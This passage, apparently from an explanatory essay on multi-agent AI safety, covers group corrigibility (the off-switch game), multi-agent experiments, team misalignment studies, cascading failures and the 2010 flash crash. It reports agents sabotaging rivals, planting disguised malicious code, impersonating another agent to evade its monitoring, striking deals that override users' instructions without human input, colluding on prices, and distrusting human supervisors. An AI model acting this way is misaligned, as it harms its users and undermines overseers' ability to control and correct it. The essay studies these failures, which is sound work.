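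Agents that work badly together can also be hard to correct. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, observed the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents built on different models share a group chat and pursue common goals. Once, the agents planned a scavenger hunt for humans and, within five minutes, added so many features that the project collapsed. This is the kind of small failure that sceptics expect. Another time, the agents spent a day searching for a document that they had only imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, they thought the people were trying to deceive them. The harm was a wasted day, and the Village is not a controlled experiment. But the agents' shared mistake had made them less willing to believe the people supervising them, and being bad at programming would not prevent that.

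### What repair depends on

The internet's cure needed a common design but no central controller. Jacobson presented part of the design in February 1987 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets the internet's technical standards, and many computers could adopt it through a single operating system. The cure also relied on senders to comply, although a sender can gain by cheating. Suppose two senders each have 20 packets in transit on a path that holds 40, and only one of them halves that number when packets go missing. If both then add packets at the same rate until the path is full again, the honest sender has 15 packets in transit after the first loss and about 8 after the third, by which time the cheat has nearly 32.

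Jacobson and Karels saw that senders alone could not guarantee fair shares of the network's capacity, so they wanted gateways to discard most of the packets from any computer that took more than its share. AI agents run by competing companies may need this kind of enforcement more than the computers of 1988 did, because the companies have stronger reasons to cheat and may not use the same software.

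Wikipedia had people to enforce its rules from early on. Bots need approval before they may edit articles, and any administrator can block one that malfunctions. Editors can also undo a bot's changes by restoring an earlier version of the page, whereas a missed dose of insulin can't be undone. Tsvetkova and colleagues call Wikipedia's bots "gated and monitored", unlike the bots that spread propaganda on social media. Wikipedia is therefore good evidence that people can control many independent agents if they set up institutions to do so, but weaker evidence about agents that nobody has to register.

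Learning from failures also depends on people surviving the first one with the means to make repairs. The early congestion collapses slowed a network that people could do without for a while, so researchers had time to measure the problem and test a remedy. A similar jam in a network that dispatches ambulances and balances the power supply could kill people before anyone worked out the cause.

A sceptic can reply that small failures usually come before large ones and serve as warnings. This is true of many systems, including the internet, where gateways were dropping packets long before anyone had stopped the collapses. But some large failures come without smaller ones first. The bank whose savers all use assistants running on one model would see no small runs before the one that emptied it. Its managers could not conclude from years without trouble that the bank was safe, so they would have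 to look for the danger in advance, for example by testing how the assistants react to invented news.

### Where the views disagree about the facts

Much of the disagreement among the four views comes down to three questions of fact:

- **Does the safety of individual agents carry over to groups?** If it does, making each device loyal would remove most of the danger. People who worry about loyal devices failing together expect that it often doesn't, and Anthropic ran experiments on this in 2026.
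- **Do failures spread?** Sceptics expect most failures to stay close to where they start, or to die down before they do much harm. If failures instead travel quickly between systems with different owners, people will have less time to stop them, and stopping them will mean shutting down more of what they depend on.
- **Do separate agents organise themselves against their instructions?** The programming tests measured whether agents can carry out a joint task that people gave them. They did not measure whether agents would choose a joint aim of their own, or hide it from the people in charge.

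## Does a group of safe agents make a safe group?

Developers mostly train and test AI agents one at a time, which may not reveal how the agents will behave as a group. Theorists have studied corrigibility in groups, asking whether agents that would each wait for human approval when alone still wait when other agents are around. Experimenters have compared how a model behaves alone with how several copies of it behave together.

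### Why an agent on its own would wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass human oversight, tell a human what it intends and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the agent off, or switch itself off. The agent wants whatever is best for the human, but isn't sure how good or bad the action would be.

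Suppose a warehouse agent can place a bulk order that is equally likely to earn the owner 10,000 euros or lose her 6,000. If the agent orders at once, she gains 2,000 euros on average. If it waits for her approval, and she always recognises a bad order, she gains 5,000 on average because she stops the order when it would lose money. Waiting is better because the owner knows something the agent doesn't. Even an agent that is 99 per cent sure the order is good does slightly better by waiting (9,900 euros against 9,840). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or not acting, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either way.

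But people make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly one time in ten, the agent that is 99 per cent sure expects only about 8,900 euros from waiting, so it orders at once. The agent with even odds still waits, because it expects 4,200 euros from waiting and 2,000 from ordering at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

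Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate exactly where the boundary lies if the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The agent waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Here μ is the value the agent expects the action to have, and |μ| is its size regardless of sign. The standard deviation σ measures how unsure the agent is, and β measures how error-prone the human is. A human with a β close to 0 almost always decides correctly, while one with a very large β is right only about half the time. In between, the human makes large mistakes less often than small ones. If β is 1 and values are in thousands of euros, the human approves an order that would lose 2,000 euros about 12 per cent of the time, but one that would lose 5,000 euros less than 1 per cent of the time.

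Suppose an agent has a σ of 2 and a human has a β of 1. The threshold is 2² / (2 × 1) = 2, or 2,000 euros, so the agent waits if it expects a gain of 1,500 euros and acts at once if it expects 3,000. If more research halves σ to 1 but leaves the estimate at 1,500 euros, the threshold falls to 500 euros and the agent acts at once. It also acts at once if σ stays at 2 but it comes to think that the human is twice as error-prone, which lowers the threshold to 1,000 euros. At the threshold, the losses that the human would prevent equal the gains that she would block by mistake. If the agent expects a large enough loss, it switches itself off without asking.

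Even a single agent is corrigible only under certain conditions. Developers can't simply make it very unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more doubt than its evidence warrants is less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance doubt against usefulness. The model also assumes that the agent can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If the agent had another way to learn this, it might disable the switch, find out what the human wants and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's objection that an agent with wrong assumptions about the human's values or rationality may resist correction even if its developers built it to be uncertain.

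### Two agents in a crisis

Agrawal and colleagues add a second agent. In their example, two countries have AI systems that watch for cyberthreats, and both systems detect a weakness in the world's undersea cables. Each can respond at once, wait for its government's approval, or switch off. The payoffs, with agent 1 first, are:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
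| **Agent 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, the governments can coordinate, and each country gets 6. If both act, their responses interfere with each other and each gets 3. If only one acts, it secures its own infrastructure and gets 4, while the country that waited gets 2.

To test whether agent 1 is corrigible on its own, we suppose that agent 2 is off. Agent 1 then gets 5 for waiting, 4 for acting and 0 for switching off, so it waits. Agent 2 gets the same payoffs when agent 1 is off, so it waits too. A developer who tested either agent alone would conclude that it defers to its government.

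With both agents running, each one's best choice depends on what the other does. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 gets 6 for waiting and 4 for acting, so it should wait too. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 gets 3 for acting and only 2 for waiting, so it should act. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both agents wait and one where both act. In each, neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no agent prefers to act or switch off in any other equilibrium. This pair fails because both agents prefer to act in the second equilibrium.

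One objection is that the agents could still reach the better equilibrium. Nothing forces them to act, and both would be better off if both waited. If agent 1 thinks agent 2 will act with probability p, its expected payoff is 6 − 4p from waiting and 4 − p from acting, so acting is better only if p is above two-thirds. An agent with no idea what its rival will do should therefore wait, and a message between the governments might be enough to reassure both.

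However, this depends on the payoffs. Suppose that acting first is worth 5 instead of 4, and a country that waits while the other acts gets 0 instead of 2. Each agent would still wait if the other were switched off, and both waiting would still be an equilibrium. But each would now act if it thought the other had more than a one in four chance of acting. Agrawal and colleagues point out that developers tend to make cautious assumptions about adversaries. In this version of the game, an agent that makes such assumptions acts without approval.

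### When waiting is no longer an equilibrium

A second example answers the objection more directly, because both agents waiting is not an equilibrium. In the version of the paper presented at a conference in May 2026, Agrawal and colleagues describe a firm with two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign, and a marketing manager can approve or stop any campaign whose agent waits. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second 60 per cent. Both agents want to maximise the firm's profit, but each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold for waiting is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone.

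These are the profits that each agent expects, again with agent 1 first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whether agent 2 launches (−0.10 against −0.18) or waits (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but agent 1 launches, so agent 2 does too. Both expect less than if they had both waited. If an agent launches, the manager, who sometimes makes mistakes, can't run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

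The formula for one agent explains why. It depends on how much an agent's action changes the outcome, given what the other agent does. If campaign 2 is already running, launching campaign 1 moves 40 per cent of the budget to campaign 1. Agent 1 expects the move to be worth 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384. Its uncertainty about the move (σ²) is only 0.32, so the threshold for waiting is 0.16. The agent acts because the expected value is above that threshold.

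This example has weaknesses of its own. Each agent alone is only just willing to wait, since 0.48 is barely below 0.5. The agents also know that they disagree, yet neither revises its estimate, whereas two employees in the same position would probably compare their evidence. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot communicate, choose at the same moment and have fixed beliefs. The closeness to 0.5 is a less serious weakness than it looks, because by the formula both launching is an equilibrium whenever each agent rates its own campaign above 0.3 and the other's equally far below zero. Agents with ratings between 0.3 and roughly 0.5 would therefore wait if alone but may both launch when paired, although for part of that range both waiting is also an equilibrium.

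Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) note in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* that two agents with exactly the human's aims can still come into conflict if they have different beliefs about what those aims are. In one of their games, under some conditions, an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the human's decisions got worse, whereas one would expect a single agent to become less willing.

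### When corrigibility carries over

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that any number of agents that would each wait alone will also wait together, whatever the others do, if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the actions' separate values. For example, an agent that waters a vineyard in Spain adds the same value whether or not another agent orders paper for an office in Japan, and vice versa, so neither gives the other a reason to act sooner.

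They call this result a knife edge, because small departures from a simple sum can break it. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits when the threshold is 0.5. If both agents acting produces a bonus of 0.15, then once the other agent has acted, the first expects its action to add 0.55 and no longer waits. An agent that started at 0.1 would expect 0.25 and still wait. A small interaction therefore breaks the guarantee only for agents already close to the threshold. Developers could leave a margin, which would need to be larger the more their agents' actions affect one another.

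They could also reduce those effects, such as by giving each agent its own files or budget. Some agents do this without instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Agents running on the older Claude models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, then abandoned most of their changes because the edits clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still completed most of their work. Putting one agent in charge made little difference, and all the games were bad.

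Agents whose work is kept separate can still share information. In another of the experiments, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They specialised, built their own tools, reviewed one another's findings and found 266 flaws. Independent agents, which had narrower instructions about where to look and used about a quarter as much computing, found 21. The two groups were about equally efficient in the parts of the code that both searched. The forum helped agents decide where to look, and one agent missing a flaw did not damage another's work.

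### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents cannot all succeed. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine, one in Go, one in Rust and one in TypeScript. The program could end up in only one of these programming languages. No agent knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

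With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would not stop it.

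The models differed greatly in how these conflicts ended. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended when one agent locked the others out, or did not end within the four hours. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. Newer models did not always start more peacefully. Some Mythos agents first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed on a truce. Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace doesn't simply grow with other abilities, since a more capable agent can also use force faster.

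In many truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained what had happened and asked a human to decide. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions because of a deal the agents had made among themselves. This ended the sabotage without returning the decision to a human, so the 98 per cent measures only how often the agents stopped fighting.

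Even perfectly loyal agents would have clashed, since two of the three principals were bound to be disappointed. But they could have avoided the sabotage by reporting the problem and waiting for an answer. The damage therefore came partly from faults in the agents that a test with one agent and one task would not have revealed. The experiment supports the claim that agents can pass tests alone and misbehave in a group, which a company needs to know before it deploys them, but it doesn't establish that perfectly aligned agents would do so.

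The experiment also can't show how often such fights happen. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, says in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that conflict is "a foreseeable outcome" of giving autonomous systems competing goals and the means to act. The researchers created the collision deliberately, and the agents had enough power over the shared machine to lock one another out. Suppose a model ends half of such collisions by force. If one software project in 100 contains a collision like this, one in 200 will end in sabotage. If only one in a million does, one in two million will. The experiment helps to estimate how often a model ends a collision by force, but not how often projects contain one. Some do, because Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

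### Copies that make the same choices

In the earlier example, a bank's 10,000 savers all use assistants running on one model. Several of Anthropic's experiments suggest that such assistants would tend to act alike. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created separate lines of work with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several gave their first story the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents was asked to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to one another and divided up the possibilities.

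It is harmless for agents to choose the same title, but the same tendency to act alike can exhaust a shared resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Asking often makes sense for a single agent, because it will be the first to notice a free place. When every agent does it, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle far more requests.

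This resembles the internet's congestion collapses, which ended when senders adopted a rule for slowing down. The agents did not find such a rule by themselves. Anthropic suggests giving them a forum where they could agree on one, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the underlying model is.

Acting alike can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense. In a pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents with the same costs sell goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.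 Equal prices alone would be weak evidence, because competition can also drive sellers with the same costs down to the same price. The explicit agreement is much stronger evidence, and it fits earlier research on pricing algorithms.

The opposite happened in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Although the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced everyone's rewards. So similarity alone doesn't predict whether agents will cooperate too much or too little.

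Anthropic cautions that agents in real use will have different backgrounds and tasks, and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would. The experiments show that copies make similar choices when they start with nearly identical information. No one yet knows how much of that similarity would remain among savers' assistants after each had spent a year with a different owner.

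### Facts that the group ignores

A group can also make a worse decision than any of its members would make alone with all the group's information. To test this, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and together these favoured the right option. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

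Suppose all four agents know that candidate A has a better degree and better references than candidate B. Only one agent knows that A made up his last job, and only one other knows that B has already done the same work successfully. If the four talk mainly about what they all know, they will choose A.

Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but groups on the other models chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of trials, worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Discussion led most of these groups to agree on the wrong option, which the shared facts favoured. Agents either never mentioned their private facts or did not insist on them once a consensus had formed. Human groups are known to make the same mistake.

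Telling agents to give more weight to what others say would create a different problem, because some of what they hear may be false. In a separate experiment, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable, so it could find the liar only by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to 62 per cent on Sonnet models but stayed near 85 per cent on Mythos 5.

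An agent that trusts everybody would be misled by the lying scout, but one that trusts nobody would ignore the colleague with the decisive fact. Anthropic points out that people handle this problem through courts, peer review and reputations, which deter people from misleading others and help a lone witness to be heard, rather than by being better judges of truth. Agents have no equivalent yet. These are failures of judgement rather than loyalty, but they still matter for oversight. With most of these models, a single agent with all the files would have been a better reviewer than a panel of four, even though a company might choose the panel because it expects four agents to notice more than one.

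### Teams that behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares groups with individuals most directly. A single agent and a team of agents, all running on the same model, worked on the same twelve tasks. In ten of them, an AI consultancy had to write a proposal for a client, and each was based on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against. In one, a regional bank wants to grow and increase its profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued these goals through discriminatory lending, which led to a settlement of 355 million dollars. In the other two tasks, agents had to write software.

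A grading program rated each proposal for business value and for ethics, measured by how well it followed the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. On average, teams running on Opus 4.1 scored higher than the single agent for business value but 2.92 points lower for ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

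The grader was an AI model and might have favoured cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. The raters were recruited online, were not experts in ethics, and did not know who had written the proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals 0.38 on average and the single agents' 0.72. The grader's scores differed more (0.42 against 0.85), but in the same direction.

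Transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that a manager agent divides the task, and constraints get lost when nobody writes them into the smaller tasks. An agent that only makes financial projections for a lender may never consider whom the lender would harm, whereas an agent that writes the whole proposal has to. The second is that agents with objections lose influence. In the consultancy, some agents ignored colleagues' emails about ethical problems and then stopped writing to those colleagues. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer had designed a balanced way of recommending news articles but approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

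These teams served their clients, giving them proposals that promised more profit. The people harmed would mostly be borrowers, patients or employees, so the view that devices should be loyal to their principals doesn't cover the case well. This is closer to the case of the German petrol stations, where programs benefited their owners at drivers' expense.

Better models sometimes narrowed the gap. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy tasks and in one of the two software tasks, which involved choosing hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the other software task, the news recommender, Opus 4.5 improved the behaviour of single agents and teams equally, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues also found large gaps with Sonnet 4, but no general gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. The lack of a gap is only partly reassuring,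 since GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. These results show that a gap can occur, but they don't show that every group of agents has one.

### Who is responsible for the whole?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that the gap does not steadily close as models improve. It repeated the software tasks with five Claude models, about 30 times for each arrangement. In the sepsis task, agents had to write a program that decides which patients to treat. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars, discharge cost 500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered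 treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. In a group of 28 patients, that is 16 or 17 more missed cases. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing Mythos Preview teams only on the news task would therefore not have revealed the large gap in the sepsis task.

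Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients and, if they noticed, to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams in the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for these three steps, the difference was 4 points. In the news task, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

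Each programmer's restraint is defensible, because developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work whenever it disagrees can also do damage. An instruction to take more initiative might help the hospital team, whose agents kept too strictly to their tasks, but worsen the conflict over programming languages, where agents went too far beyond theirs.

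The most effective approach was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Together, these measures brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, even in the worst runs. In the news task, they worked for every model except Opus 4.6, for which they closed only part of the gap. More familiar remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models, but reviews by colleagues, special reviewers or the manager did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

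*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further and argues that a group's safety depends more on who interacts with whom, and in what order, than on the models. It reports that the same agents can produce very different outcomes when they speak in a different order. The other experiments support only part of this. Who had authority mattered a great deal in the hospital teams, but Shen and colleagues found that structure had little effect on the gap across 90 differently organised consultancies. The choice of model also made a large difference, as the truces with Mythos 5 show.

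Nearly all the detailed evidence on these teams comes from Anthropic or researchers working with it, and most of it concerns Claude models. The agents usually had one owner and a common goal, which should make them easier to control than agents that belong to rivals. A hospital can appoint a safety lead with authority over all nine of its agents, but the two countries in the cyber crisis could do the same only if each let an outsider overrule its own system. Otherwise, they would have to negotiate rules for when their agents must wait, and find a way to check that the other side's agent follows them.

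## Do local failures stay local?

Two simple models explain why a failure may stay small in one system but spread through another that looks much the same. The history of markets, power grids and AI agents shows how reliable these models are.

### Two models of spreading failure

In the first model, each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

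1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each failure causes an average of R further failures, the average total, including the first, is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the calculated total has no limit, and a single failure can spread until everything has failed or somebody intervenes.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, applies a version of this model to AI agents. R is the number of agents to which a faulty agent passes its work before somebody corrects it, multiplied by the chance that each recipient goes wrong too. If a faulty agent hands work to three others an hour, runs for two hours before anyone corrects it, and misleads 15 per cent of the recipients, its R is 3 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.9. Correcting it after one hour would halve R to 0.45 and cut the expected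 total from 10 failures to fewer than 2.

Connecting two safe systems can produce a much less safe one. Suppose each failure at a company causes an average of 0.5 more failures there. Each initial failure then leads to an average of 2 failures in total, including itself. If two such companies connect their agents, and each failure also causes an average of 0.4 failures at the other company, then R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, rises to 0.9 and the expected total rises to 10. Neither company has changed its agents, and neither could have discovered the problem by testing only its own.

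It is hard to tell how close R is to 1 from seeing only a few failures. If failures trigger one another independently and at random, 41 per cent of initial failures cause no others when R is 0.9, and 37 per cent when R is 0.99. Yet the average chain is ten times as long when R is 0.99.

The second model comes from the theoretical ecologist Robert May, who asked in 1972 whether a large network of interacting species would settle down after a small disturbance. He assumed that each species would return to its normal numbers if left alone, and that links between species were random. Such a network is almost certainly stable if

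σ√(SC) < 1

S is the number of parts in the network, and C is the share of possible links between them that exist. σ is the typical strength of a link (the standard deviation of the links' effects), on a scale where 1 is the rate at which a part recovers by itself. If σ is 0.3 and C is 0.1, a network of 100 parts has a σ√(SC) of 0.95 and is stable, but one of 200 parts has a σ√(SC) of 1.34 and is not. The larger network is unstable because it has more parts and links, even though each is no worse than in the smaller one.

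The usual objection to May's formula is that real networks are not random. Forests and coral reefs contain far more species than the formula seems to allow, and ecologists have spent decades working out which patterns of links make this possible. In May's model, a link is as likely to amplify a disturbance as to dampen it, but engineers can choose links that dampen disturbances, as they did when they programmed computers to send less data over a congested internet.

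But a network can also be less stable than a random one. Suppose every link has a strength of 0.3 and pushes in the same direction, as when each trading program sells because others have sold. The pushes then add up instead of partly cancelling out, and the condition for stability becomes roughly 0.3 × S × C < 1. With C still at 0.1, the limit falls from about 111 parts to about 33. May's formula therefore can't predict when a particular grid or market will fail, but it is a reason to examine how the parts respond to one another as well as how reliable each one is.

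### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises a report in which two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events. The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

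Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Early in the day, buyers had standing orders for nearly 6 billion dollars' worth of E-Minis, enough to absorb a large sale without much effect on the price. By 2.30 p.m. these orders had fallen to 2.65 billion dollars.

At 2.32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The company set it to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The company had last sold this many contracts by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, while this one took 20 minutes.

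High-frequency traders probably bought the first batches. Their programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long. The traders built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, and the price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

With few other buyers left, the fast traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9 per cent rule, this volume alone meant the fund's program had to sell about 2,400 more contracts over the next minute. High volume is normally a sign of plenty of buyers, but here much of it came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

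By 28 seconds past 2.45, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), in testimony to the US Senate about the exchange's records, described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

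By then the fall had spread to ordinary shares. Some traders had been buying cheap E-Minis while selling the corresponding shares, which carried the selling pressure into the share market. Many firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved so suddenly, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers when sellers most needed them.

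Firms that had to keep quoting prices, even when they did not want to trade, had posted absurd ones that they never expected anyone to accept. Orders to sell at any price were now filled at these prices, and some shares sold for a cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The Dow Jones index, which had been down almost 1,000 points, ended the day down 348.

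The exchange's pause helped because it stopped everyone at once and gave buyers time to return. The firms made things worse by stopping separately, which left the others with fewer trading partners. The exchange's pause also covered only the E-Mini, and some shares kept falling while the E-Mini recovered. A halt that covers only part of a connected system may leave the rest in trouble.

One successful pause does not prove that pauses work, because low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. Regulators were still persuaded enough to introduce five-minute halts for individual shares whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The existing market-wide halts had not been triggered.

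### Fast traders, a large seller and a manipulator

People still disagree about how much each participant contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. It classes 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded on 6 May as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up 29 per cent of that day's volume, a smaller share than on the previous days, and they managed their holdings much as usual while the price was falling. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could.

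If this is right, trading programs can help crash a market without changing their behaviour. The same behaviour sped up price changes only slightly on calm days but deepened the fall when there were few buyers. Testing the programs on an ordinary day would not have revealed the danger.

The brokerage Themis Trading puts more of the blame on the fast traders. It argues that the large order was not the problem, and that the fund's program finished in 20 minutes only because fast traders had inflated the volume. The fund's 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5 per cent of the 5.1 million traded that day. But the program sold 35,000 of them in the 13 minutes before the pause, out of about 80,000 sold by all investors who were reducing their holdings. The two explanations are compatible, since selling raised the volume and higher volume made the program sell faster.

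The official report and the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues are not fully independent of each other. Part of the report's account is based on an early version of the paper, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The trading data are confidential, so other researchers probably cannot check the results.

Years later, US authorities said that market manipulation by Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, had also contributed to the crash. He had used a program to place sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders expect prices to fall. According to Fortune (2016), these orders were worth about $200 million and made up more than a fifth of all orders in the period. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and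 sell orders, and that the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

Sarao admitted distorting prices on several other days, when the market did not collapse. His orders may have helped cause the collapse on 6 May, but they can't explain why the market was so vulnerable. The missing buyers and the programs' reactions to one another explain that better.

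### The 50.2 hertz problem

Engineers in Germany found a similar weakness in the power grid before it caused a disaster. Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, meaning the current completes 50 cycles per second. The frequency rises when power stations supply more electricity than people use and falls when they supply less.

In the 2000s, German connection rules required small solar installations to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This made sense for a single installation, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power, and disconnecting helps a little. The rule became dangerous only when Germany had more than a million installations, most of which would have disconnected at the same moment.

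Suppose the grid has a surplus of 1 gigawatt, and this pushes the frequency up to 50.2 hertz. A million inverters, each supplying 10 kilowatts, then disconnect together and remove 10 gigawatts, turning the surplus into a shortage of 9 gigawatts. Grid operators in continental Europe keep about 3 gigawatts of fast reserves for sudden losses, so they would have to cut off customers or risk a large blackout.

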